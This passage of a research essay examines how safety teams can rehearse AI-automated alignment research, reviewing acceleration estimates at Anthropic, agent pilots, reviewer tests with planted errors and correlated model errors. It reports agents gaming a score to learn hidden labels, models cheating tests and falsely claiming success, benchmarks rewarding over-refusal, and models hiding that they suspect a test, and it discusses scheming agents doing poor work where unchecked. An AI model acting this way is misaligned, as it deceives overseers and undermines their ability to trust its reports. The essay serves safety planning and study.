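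Anthropic may simply use agents more heavily than DeepMind does, or give them more important work. But DeepMind's explanation for Argon closely resembles Anthropic's first explanation for Mythos Preview, which credited human research. Anthropic's change of slope became visible only after several more models, so DeepMind's one above-trend score could be an isolated jump or the start of a similar change. Comparing the two companies would require both to use the same index, baseline and rule about unreleased models.

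By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Strictly, the term means an AI that designs its successor without human help, but Kavukcuoglu used it for AI that helps people build the successor, which is compatible with people steering 88% of the code. His description may reflect real change since the October report, or only a looser way of talking. The interview included no measurement to compare with the steady index, so the October report remains the better evidence, though it may already be out of date.

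### Rehearsing while the frontier moves

In METR's March exercise, players had to imagine agents that nobody had. By October, Anthropic's employees were working every day with models stronger than any the public could use. If METR is right, AI is already changing the pace of research inside at least one company, with people still in charge, which is part of what other teams are trying to imagine. A safety team there can rehearse by recording how its ordinary work goes.

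An outside team has to use public models, which lag behind a company's internal ones, and the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If public models are four months behind and progress is twice as fast as before, the gap is as large as an eight-month lag used to produce. The company can also run far more agents at once. A pilot with public models may therefore underestimate both what agents can do and how much output people would have to review. Outside teams could reduce this problem by asking a company to run the same pilot on an internal model and return only a few summary figures, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of errors reviewers missed.

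Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to tie a safety decision to a measured speedup. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. In its August risk report, the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. When METR worked through the private numbers, they came to 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but KSL reports METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

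A method with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold and is still evaluating what follows from that. A playbook with a similar trigger should state in advance whose estimate counts and what happens when the interval includes the threshold. It would be safer to start preparations that take a long time, such as better security, when the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold, since waiting for the lower end could delay them by many months.

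### Comparing safety with capabilities

A company-wide speedup mostly describes how fast models are getting stronger. A playbook needs to know whether safety work is keeping up. Chan and colleagues, whose metrics for the automation of AI research include how researchers spend their time and how much of the budget goes to computing, raise the worry that automation could speed up capabilities more than safety. A lab could apply metrics of this kind to both sorts of team:

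| Metric | What to record for each team | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time on matched tasks | Hours with and without AI for jobs that both teams do, such as launching a training run | One team has better tools or more practice |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments, reading, review and meetings | One team's work contains more that agents can speed up |
| Capital share | Spending on compute and AI as a share of all research spending | The company gives one team more AI labour |
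| Oversight | Share of AI output that people review, errors found later, and attempts by agents to get round controls | One team gains speed by checking less |

Matched tasks make the comparison fairer, but they cannot show the whole difference, because safety teams may spend more of their time on work that agents do badly. Suppose a capabilities team and a safety team have identical agents and equal budgets, and the agents speed up the work they are suited to by a factor of 12. If that work makes up 52% of the capabilities team's total but only 30% of the safety team's, the safety team's overall speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/12), or 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the capabilities team. After a year, the capabilities team will have done about 23 months of work at the old pace and the safety team about 17, a gap of six months.

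A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog points out that measuring the fraction of work done by AI doesn't capture how AI changes what a company works on. A lab could address this by choosing a set list of tasks before it introduces a new model and reusing some of them for the next one. It should also record which results people used, since a safety team could produce twice as many evaluations without learning any more about its models.

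No lab appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI breaks down the figures on its agents by step, such as launching a run or writing code, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI. Anthropic has some of the data it would need, because it has shown METR survey results on AI's effect by team and code counts for some research teams. The ratio between the two speedups would help competitors much less than an account of what causes them, so McCandlish's reason for the redactions applies only weakly to it. He has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress, which would be a natural place to publish the ratio.

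## Where the cases agree and where they differ

Each rehearsal or study from 2025 and 2026 reproduced only part of crunch time. Only METR's game included agents as strong as a playbook is likely to assume, and the players had to imagine those agents.

| Case | Agents | Tasks | Deadline and stakes | Measured | Assumptions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's tabletop exercise at METR | Imagined | Players' own projects, acted out | Both imagined | Players' guesses at their output | Slowest step; speed, as a guess |
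| Sankaran and Banerjee's sprint at Microsoft | Real | A paper on a set topic | Real 100-minute limit; nothing depended on the paper | Logged decisions, participants' comments | Checking; slowest step |
| METR's two developer trials | Real | Developers' own tasks | No set deadline; real contributions to live projects | Task time with and without AI | Speed |
| Nadgir and colleagues' reproduction trial | Real | Rerunning published research | Real three-hour limit; nothing depended on the result | Session time with and without an agent | Speed |
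| Wen and colleagues' April pilot | Real | An open problem, with small models as stand-ins | Five days of work; nothing depended on the result | Performance gap recovered | Carrying over; checking |
| Chen and colleagues' August pilot | Real | Ten known failures, mostly in small models | Real 48-hour limit in most runs; nothing depended on the result | Share of the safety gap closed | Carrying over; checking |
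| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Real, some unreleased | The company's ordinary work | Real competition, real stakes | Pace of progress, staff reports | Speed; slowest step |

Nobody measured how long a team takes to adopt new agents, which planners need to know to work out when a playbook's first project can start. No team needed the results for a pending safety decision, so nobody has seen how a team behaves when it must choose between an unchecked answer and no answer.

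METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the most realistic work, but outsiders can see little of its evidence. According to the report, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Where the time goes

The cases agree most clearly about what slows a project down. Once agents can carry out an idea quickly, the project waits for people to evaluate the output, for reviewers to approve it, for long experiments to finish, or for someone to design a metric worth improving. Kwa describes this as nested loops. Faster agents mainly shorten the innermost loop, writing code with an agent, which takes minutes. A short experiment that a researcher looks over takes hours, and peer review, collecting data from people, and training runs take days or weeks.

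This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of it is arithmetic, since speeding up one step always increases the other steps' share of the total time. Kwa's rules made agents very fast and left everything else unchanged, so the players were almost bound to reach this conclusion. The three Microsoft teams worked separately, but Sankaran and Banerjee treat their agreement as convergence within one session, not as replication. Anthropic's two pilots share two authors, Wen and Kirchner, who were describing systems they had helped to build. The best outside support comes from He and colleagues' study of 802 software developers, in which the number of proposed changes per reviewer roughly doubled. However, those developers were doing ordinary software work and had orders to produce more.

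The cases also had different slow steps, which call for different remedies. Approval and review took up most of the time in Kwa's schedule, and a team can shorten these by agreeing on dates in advance. The Microsoft teams ran out of time to read, which an agreement with a reviewer would not have fixed. Wen and colleagues struggled to build a score that agents could not game. Judging by these cases, coding will probably stop being the slow step, but a team has to find out from its own projects what will replace it.

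The evidence about metrics is the firmest, because Chen and colleagues ran a comparison. They set three teams of eight agents to work on jailbreaks in the same small model and varied only the public benchmark used for scoring. Every team raised its own score, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. They then tested each team's winning method on three measures the team had not worked on. On average, those scores changed by no more than 0.03, where a perfect score is 1.

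Two of the benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing too much. Methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80% and 95% of the gap on those two benchmarks, while methods that passed closed 29% and 43%. The agents trained and scored 453 methods, and the winners were almost useless outside the benchmark used to select them. A poor metric can therefore waste a great deal of agent work. Designing a good metric may be the slowest step, but that is less certain because Anthropic's researchers have not reported how many hours they spent on it.

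A score also needs protecting from the agents that receive it. In the April pilot, agents picked the five test questions they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers to each, and learned the correct labels by seeing which answer raised the score.

METR's finding that Anthropic faced no significant bottleneck may be compatible with the other cases, because METR looked for anything that would prevent further progress over the next year, while Kwa's players looked for whatever set the pace of their own projects. A company with slow reviews can still progress faster by running more projects at once. Anthropic also doesn't need another company's permission to test its own models, whereas METR has to wait for permission to test the models of other companies.

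The assessment may also have missed the slow steps that matter most for safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the assessment's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which people can evaluate quickly. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

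### Whether agents need starting directions

Anthropic's two pilots had different results when people suggested where agents should start. In April, nine Opus 4.6 agents that were each given a different vague direction did much better than nine that were given none. In August, ideas from experienced researchers made no difference to how well Opus 4.8 agents did. The model, the task and the kind of direction all changed between the pilots, and a team deciding whether to write directions needs to know which change mattered.

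The newer model may be better at choosing what to try, but it was no better at varying its methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the August methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. If Opus 4.8 agents did not need directions, it was because using similar methods did them little harm.

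The difference in tasks could explain why. The August failures had a large literature, and every team received a survey of it, whether or not the team also received a human idea. Agents lose little by converging on published methods when those methods already work fairly well. In April, the best of four published methods recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so agents that converged on familiar ideas had more to lose.

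The directions also changed, from a phrase each in April to full designs in August that had taken someone up to eight hours. Agents were told to implement these designs faithfully before trying anything else. In development runs for the April pilot, detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results than vague directions did. The model and task were the same with either kind of direction, so this is the most direct evidence that the form of a direction matters. The evidence is still weak, because the runs were small and an experienced person's detailed idea may be better than Claude's.

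The August test on jailbreaks suggests that the two pilots tested slightly different things. The teams that Chen and colleagues started with five different human ideas soon lost their extra variety. In the second half of the runs, their entropy was near 0.4 bits, like that of the other teams. Entropy is about 0.4 bits when, for example, 92% of recent methods belong to one family and the rest belong to a second.

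In April, the directed agents stayed different from one another for much longer. The August agents were free to drop their starting idea after a fair try, and they read the shared leaderboard before each new attempt, which may have made them more alike. The August results are therefore good evidence that different starting points are not enough, but they provide little evidence about whether lasting variety would help.

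One small test suggests that requiring more surprising methods might help. Chen and colleagues ran agents that could train a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. These filtered agents beat the unfiltered ones on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking. In separate audits, their method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the best unfiltered one, but their method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the best unfiltered one and barely better than no training. There was only one filtered run per failure, so any of these results could be due to luck.

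April's result comes from one team of each kind and August's from 60 runs, so August's is more reliable for well-studied failures. The task and the kind of direction explain the contrast at least as well as the newer model does. To separate these explanations, someone could give Opus 4.8 teams one-line directions on jailbreaks, tell each agent to keep to its own direction, and compare them with undirected teams. Seven teams of each kind, with five agents per team running for 48 hours at $4 an hour per agent, would cost about $13,400 plus the chips. Until someone runs that test, a safety team could write the one-line directions, which take minutes, and skip the eight-hour proposals when the problem already has a good literature.

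### How quickly findings expire

If the newer model turns out to be the explanation, April's advice about directions went out of date in four months. The result of METR's first developer trial, which used data from February to June 2025, did not last much longer. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* remarked that the result was based on Claude 3.5 and that Claude 4 might be different, "Or might not be." Estimates from a follow-up that began that August pointed towards a speedup instead.

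Better tools may not explain the whole change, since the trials also differed in other ways. The earlier finding is out of date, and METR (2026) now also considers the design behind it unreliable. METR expects to keep redesigning its methods as models improve.

This affects slow studies most. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' time horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months, so a study that takes that long from first task to publication describes agents with less than a third of the current horizon.

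Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have held up just as poorly. METR's estimate of 1.9 was well above Greenblatt's forecast for the year. Thezvi points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Some of the increase came from including unreleased models, so the figures do not mean that progress itself sped up that much in six weeks.

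A finding can also fail because the project changes, even if the agents barely do. A researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, gives an example in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. The project was to split a network's parameters into simpler parts. Most of the work was a loop of training toy models with many settings, studying the figures, changing something and starting again. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make this work 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier. Many agents would repeat the loop a few times on their own, and people would review a selection of the results.

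Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate for the project to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results needed more thought. The researcher still believed the original figure for work on toy models, but had generalised it too far.

Agents speed up the loop less when training runs are longer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one round takes 45 minutes of training and four hours of analysis, and agents cut the analysis to 30 minutes. The round shrinks from 4.75 hours to 1.25, a speedup of 3.8. If training takes three hours, the same agents shrink the round from 7 hours to 3.5, a speedup of 2. If the results are also harder to read and the analysis takes an hour even with agents, the speedup is 1.75.

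Both estimates are one person's guesses about tools that did not yet exist. Another researcher, who had already made their own experiments quick to repeat, replied that the dull parts of research would not be easy to automate. But the reason for the revision applies widely, because safety teams often start with small models and have to finish with large ones. METR's players also guessed 3 to 5 times, in a game too short for a long training run to finish.

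The August pilot contains a similar reversal. On sycophancy in a small model, agents that could use any permitted data but only plain supervised training closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents that could also choose the training method. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, it closed 65% of the gap by changing only the data. The target model, the range of failures and the scoring were all different, so both results can be right. But a team could not have predicted either result from the other, and a team that saw only the sycophancy result might conclude that better data is worth little.

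### A procedure for one rehearsal

Findings go out of date and often do not apply elsewhere, so a team needs rehearsals small enough to repeat. Each one can follow the same six steps.

1. Choose one decision in the playbook that could go either way, such as how many people will review agents' work. "How useful are agents?" is too broad, because no answer to it changes a particular entry.
2. Write down a prediction and the result that would change the plan. Sankaran and Banerjee do something like this when they say that their case for new tools would weaken if teams recovered through practice or facilitation alone. Without a written threshold, a team can explain away almost any result.
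3. Run the cheapest test that could produce that result. Records of past projects can show how long reviews take. A tabletop exercise may be enough for a question about waiting, but a question about errors needs real output.
4. Have someone who did not do the work score it. The developers in METR's first trial could not tell that AI was slowing them down. On the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, even an independent scorer may share the reviewers' blind spots.
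5. Revise the playbook, and record the agent, the kind of project and the date behind each change. When one of these no longer matches, the team knows which entries to doubt.
6. Set a trigger for repeating the test. A new agent or a new kind of project should count, with a date as a backstop. The test itself must be quick. Kwa notes that METR would have to run the proposed game with 50-hour agents before it became obsolete.

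### An invented team works through it

The following team and its results are invented for illustration. Eight people build tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Under their playbook, agents will write 20 new tests a week at crunch time, and two people will review them. Each reviewer has 30 hours a week for this, which allows three hours per test. The team chooses to examine whether two reviewers are enough.

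They predict that a reviewer will need three hours per test and catch 80% of the serious errors. They agree to change the plan if reviewers catch 19 or fewer of 30 planted errors, or take more than four hours per test on average. The chance of reviewers catching 19 or fewer is about 3% if their true catch rate is 80%, and about 95% if it is 50%. Both figures assume that all the errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching another, which is only roughly true.

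Current agents write 15 tests. One member of the team then plants 30 errors, modelled on mistakes in the team's own past work. Half are coding errors, such as a grader that counts a refusal as a success. The other half are errors in what the test measures, such as a question a model could answer without the dangerous skill. Some tests get four errors and some get none, so reviewers cannot stop when they reach an expected number.

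Two people review the tests, and a fourth person, who neither wrote nor reviewed them, decides whether each comment identifies a fault clearly enough for someone to fix it. The team budgets 45 hours for reviewing, 24 for planting and 8 for scoring, in total about a quarter of one week's work for eight people.

The reviewers take 3.2 hours per test, which is close to the prediction, but they catch only 17 of the 30 errors, which is below the threshold. They find 14 of the 15 coding errors but only 3 of the 15 errors in what the tests measure. Adding reviewers who work the same way would probably not fix this weakness.

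The team decides that before an agent builds a test, a person will write half a page on what the test should measure and what could make its result misleading. A second person will compare the finished test with that page. The team expects this to add two hours per test, for a total of 5.2 hours. Twenty tests a week would then take 104 hours, which requires four reviewers. Two reviewers could handle 11 tests, and the team needs its other six people elsewhere, so it lowers the planned output to 11 tests a week.

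The new step is a guess, so the team tries it on six fresh tests with 12 planted measurement faults in total. The team predicts that reviewers will catch nine, and it will drop the step if they catch four or fewer. If the step made no difference and reviewers still caught faults at the old rate of 3 in 15, there would be about a 93% chance that the team would drop it.

The team will repeat the exercise after four months, or sooner if a new agent completes 50% more of the team's 20 saved tasks than the current one or if the team's work moves from small models to production models. Until then, the team logs every error found in tests its reviewers have already approved. Because the planted errors all copy mistakes the team knows about, the log is its best chance of noticing other kinds.

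## What a rehearsal with weaker agents cannot show

The invented team could count the errors its reviewers missed because it had planted those errors itself. At crunch time, nobody will have a list of the errors in the agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, argued in May 2026 that automated alignment research could therefore produce a convincing case that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research weren't trying to mislead anyone. If they are right, a team could do well in every rehearsal and still get its most important decision wrong.

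### From research results to a verdict on safety

The argument has five steps:

1. The end product of automated alignment research is an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the model.
2. Producing the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. They then have to combine many uncertain results whose errors may be related.
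3. Because human judgement on such tasks is flawed, the research will contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people do it or agents that learned from human feedback.
4. The agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than people's.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In alignment, a developer might deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

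They conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time. Training agents on human approval will not make them this reliable, because people may approve wrong answers.

The last step is most convincing for a model that behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm. Milder failures often show up in a limited release, which gives developers some of the feedback that, according to the argument, they lack.

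Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting agents' errors to be harder to spot:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that survive it are mostly ones that people fail to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Agents that share weights, training methods and data tend to go wrong together.
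- Agents produce more research, so a safety assessment may draw on far more results, with more hidden links between them.
- The case for a very capable system's safety may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

Pressure to please reviewers could leave an agent with errors that are harder to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 50 coding slips, of which reviewers notice 90%, and 50 bad inferences, of which they notice 20%. Training removes the errors they notice and leaves 5 slips and 40 bad inferences. The agent now makes fewer than half as many errors, but reviewers with the same abilities would catch only 28% of them, down from 55%.

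Most of these reasons are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. This shows that agents pass off bad work as good, but the testers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to find. There is better evidence that models' errors are correlated.

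### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a single sound study would be enough to justify the conclusion. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that this theory has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, every study is wrong. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong overall, provided that its chance of failing for some other reason, q, satisfies:

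0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This gives a q of about 0.053, and the chance that all ten studies are wrong is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^10 ≈ 0.05

The risk is 500 million times higher than it looked, although no individual study has become less reliable. Adding a hundred more studies that use the same theory would leave the risk at 5%. To reduce the risk, the team would have to test the theory or find evidence that does not depend on it. A reviewer who checks the studies one at a time may never notice that they all depend on the same theory.

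AI models do share errors to an unusual degree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If k forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

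k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number of such models would be worth 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Those models are now old, but newer models' mistakes may not be more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped most among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

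Taking a vote among models does not solve this. On a legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These studies support the claim that agents' errors are related, but they used questions with known answers, so they cannot show how closely related the errors in a body of alignment research would be.

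### What the pilots left out

Anthropic's two pilots avoided most of these difficulties because their tasks could be graded by outcome, so nobody had to rely on the agents' judgement or a reviewer's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Neither pilot asked agents to judge from their results whether to deploy a model. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether agents can judge what a benchmark reveals about real-world behaviour, or whether people would notice if the agents judged it badly.

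The pilots also lacked agents that were able and motivated to deceive their overseers. Bowkis sets this danger aside to show that well-meaning agents could be enough to cause a disaster. Even the agents that cheated in the August pilot were not trying hard to escape detection. A scheming agent could do good work where people can check it and poor work elsewhere, or hold back its best ideas. A rehearsal that reveals no such behavior is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming agent might behave well until more was at stake.

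An agent may also recognise the rehearsal as a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%.

The output will be larger too. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or nearly a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 86 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as those people could read.

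That ratio probably exaggerates the burden on reviewers. By the same arithmetic, nine agents working nonstop would write nine times as much as a thousand people could read, yet the researchers in Anthropic's April pilot understood the methods their nine agents had found without needing to read every step. With 10,000 agents, people would depend much more on other AIs to choose and summarise what they read, and a small pilot does not show whether those summaries would fail to mention the agents' errors.

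Lermen adds that people check an automated system less carefully once its first few outputs turn out well. A short rehearsal tests reviewers when they are most alert. A team could look for this decline in care by planting errors at irregular intervals over several months of ordinary work.

Real rivalry between developers is harder to reproduce. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that do not. A developer might accept a method that is 2 to 10 times slower during a coordinated pause, but would be unlikely to in an all-out race. In a rehearsal, a team can choose the slower method without losing customers or its lead. Players in a tabletop exercise can pretend to have rivals, but nobody's job or company depends on what they decide.

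### Carlsmith's case for starting with checkable work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, and some resembles ordinary science, where experiments or proofs can test a claim. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

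Much alignment research is experimental, and he sees no reason why it should be harder to evaluate than biology or physics. Agents could therefore take it over first. Teams could then use a huge amount of experimental work to develop better ways of checking conceptual research, including tests of how far agents' good behaviour extends beyond the tasks people can grade.

In one such test, researchers train an agent on problems at the first of three difficulty levels and see how it does at the second, where they can still grade the answers. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at the third, where they can't. In another test, physicists who don't know string theory use an AI that does to try to reproduce a recent result the AI has never seen. If they succeed, their way of supervising the AI may also work on questions that no human expert can answer.

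Bowkis and colleagues object that there is no way to measure how well an agent's skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade. Suppose a team trains an agent to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict the wrong thing very well. Success at level 2 is evidence about level 3 only if the levels differ in difficulty alone.

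The two sides agree on several points. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk. His immediate goal is an AI researcher as good as the best human experts, not a superintelligence, and he is cautiously optimistic that people can do the conceptual work needed to reach that goal. He also says that level-by-level tests fail if an agent is deliberately manipulating the evidence. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much conceptual work remains after the experiments, and whether people can do it well enough in time.

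A team could roughly estimate how much a safety assessment depends on judgement by writing a mock one from the results of its next pilot. It would mark every sentence that no experiment could settle, then have two people estimate the risk separately. A large gap between their estimates would suggest that much depends on judgement, but a small gap would be less informative because both people could have made the same mistake.

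### Errors in human research

Another reply is that human research is full of undetected errors too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. It found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. These counts depend on the checker, which may miss some mistakes and report others that don't exist.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* assessed papers with nine major errors each. They found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper, and short training courses barely improved their performance.

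This is a good reason to compare agents with human teams that make mistakes, as real ones do. If people working without agents would make more serious mistakes, or finish too late, imperfect agents could still reduce the risk. But Bowkis already allows for human error. Poor human reviewing strengthens part of the argument, because the same reviewers would have to catch the agents' mistakes.

### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

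Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that agents are quickly taking over the execution of research, which leaves formalization and strategic judgement as the bottleneck. Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to know that a test measures it. Strategic judgement means deciding which questions matter.

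In March 2026, David Africa expected agents to do nearly all well-specified technical tasks within 6 to 12 months. He thought they might make formalization about twice as productive, with no larger change for 18 months. He had plenty of evidence about technical tasks, but called the quantitative evidence on formalization "Thin!" and relied mainly on what researchers had told him. Three of the five research programmes he considered said they had not yet found the right precise questions.

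Some later evidence supports him. Agents designed poor studies for two unpublished papers, and models designed evaluations for METR that its staff did not find useful. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in June 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence, likewise says that models lack the research judgement of the best people. It suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, a task much like formalization.

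The August pilot shows that agents can choose methods for a well-defined problem, but not whether they can define one. Starting agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not help, but people had already formalized the problem by defining the ten failures and choosing the benchmarks.

Africa's dates look less reliable than his ranking of the tasks. He expected well-specified mathematics to be automated 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning, and noted that the best model scored 37.5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September. FrontierMath supplies the questions, so this score is not evidence about formalization, but it shows how quickly a forecast can go wrong. METR has since placed one model borderline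 above its threshold for designing evaluations. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that skills without clear scores may lag behind the others by less than a few years.

Africa names two developments that could overturn his view. New tools might derive testable predictions from a formal definition, which would make definitions much easier to check. Research taste might also turn out to be a by-product of better general reasoning.

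If agents are obviously bad at judgement, people will have to make the judgements themselves and will mainly lose time. Bowkis's argument concerns agents whose judgement is bad but convincing. A playbook should therefore record whether reviewers can tell good judgement from bad, as well as how often agents judge well.

### What planted errors can reveal

Several studies have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into 30 papers, and the best systems caught about 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used papers from eight fields, and its best setup found 71.6% of the errors, according to Litvak.

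Combining reviewers helped in Litvak's study, where the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. It works better here than in the vote on Colombian law because only one reviewer has to catch an error, as long as somebody can confirm it. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. A safety team that plants errors should therefore delete information as well as insert false statements.

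Catch rates can also give a rough estimate of how many natural errors remain. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors of one kind and find 12 natural ones, the paper probably contained about 20 (12/0.6), so about 8 remain. This assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, which nobody has established. The method also cannot estimate the errors that Bowkis's argument is about, those of a kind that no reviewer catches. Litvak points out that the calculation would then divide by zero.

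The test can include only errors its designers can think of. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI reviewers found nearly all of them. People will also struggle to plant a mistake that only an AI would make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents hide errors in a body of research while a separate team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This would produce less familiar mistakes, though still only ones current agents can make.

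Most planted errors are within a single paper, so they do not test how reviewers combine evidence. To test this, a team could secretly break a measuring tool and give reviewers ten reports that all depend on it. Reviewers would estimate the overall risk, and the team would see whether anyone asked about the tool. This would directly test whether reviewers notice a shared assumption, but only one that the team already knows is shared.

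### Replaying questions with known answers

A team can also give agents a research question that people have settled since the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues propose taking the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project, having agents continue from some point in the middle, and comparing their work with what the original researchers did. They also suggest having agents forecast groups of related events. If an agent treats related events as independent, its forecasts will be too confident, and the team will see this once the outcomes are known.

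Replays could also test Africa's claim. Researchers would give agents a vague concern that someone has since turned into a useful definition. Experts would then rank the agents' definitions alongside the human one without knowing which was which. The experts might reject a good definition just because it was unfamiliar, so the team should also check which definitions led to correct predictions.

Another version uses tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot. The non-experts supervise an agent, standing in for people supervising a superhuman AI, and the experts then assess how well they did. This tests supervision methods on real mistakes, but it cannot detect errors that the experts also miss.

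All replays are biased toward questions that people have managed to settle, and the questions that matter most at crunch time may be ones nobody knows how to settle. Suitable projects are also scarce, since each new model's training data usually includes more recent work. Using an older model makes more projects available, but it widens the gap between the agents in the rehearsal and the stronger ones the team is preparing for.

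### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Having a weaker model align a stronger one comes closest to the situation a playbook has to handle. Claude Sonnet 5 has done this with an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, but a method from the April pilot made no measurable difference to a production model. In both cases, people could still evaluate the stronger model well enough to tell whether the attempt had worked.

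Irving expects a sharp change once models become too capable for people to supervise, and told 80,000 Hours that no current data come from beyond that point. He compares the situation to training an AI to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength. The AI learns tricks that work only on that opponent, then loses badly to a better one. A model trained on human approval might likewise become good at satisfying people while getting worse at the real task.

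Crunch-time plans also involve a series of models, each helping to show that the next is safe, but a rehearsal usually tests only one step. If each step had a 98% chance of a correct verdict and the errors were independent, the chance of ten correct verdicts in a row would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. A team can rehearse several steps with older models, but only steps where people can still check the answers.

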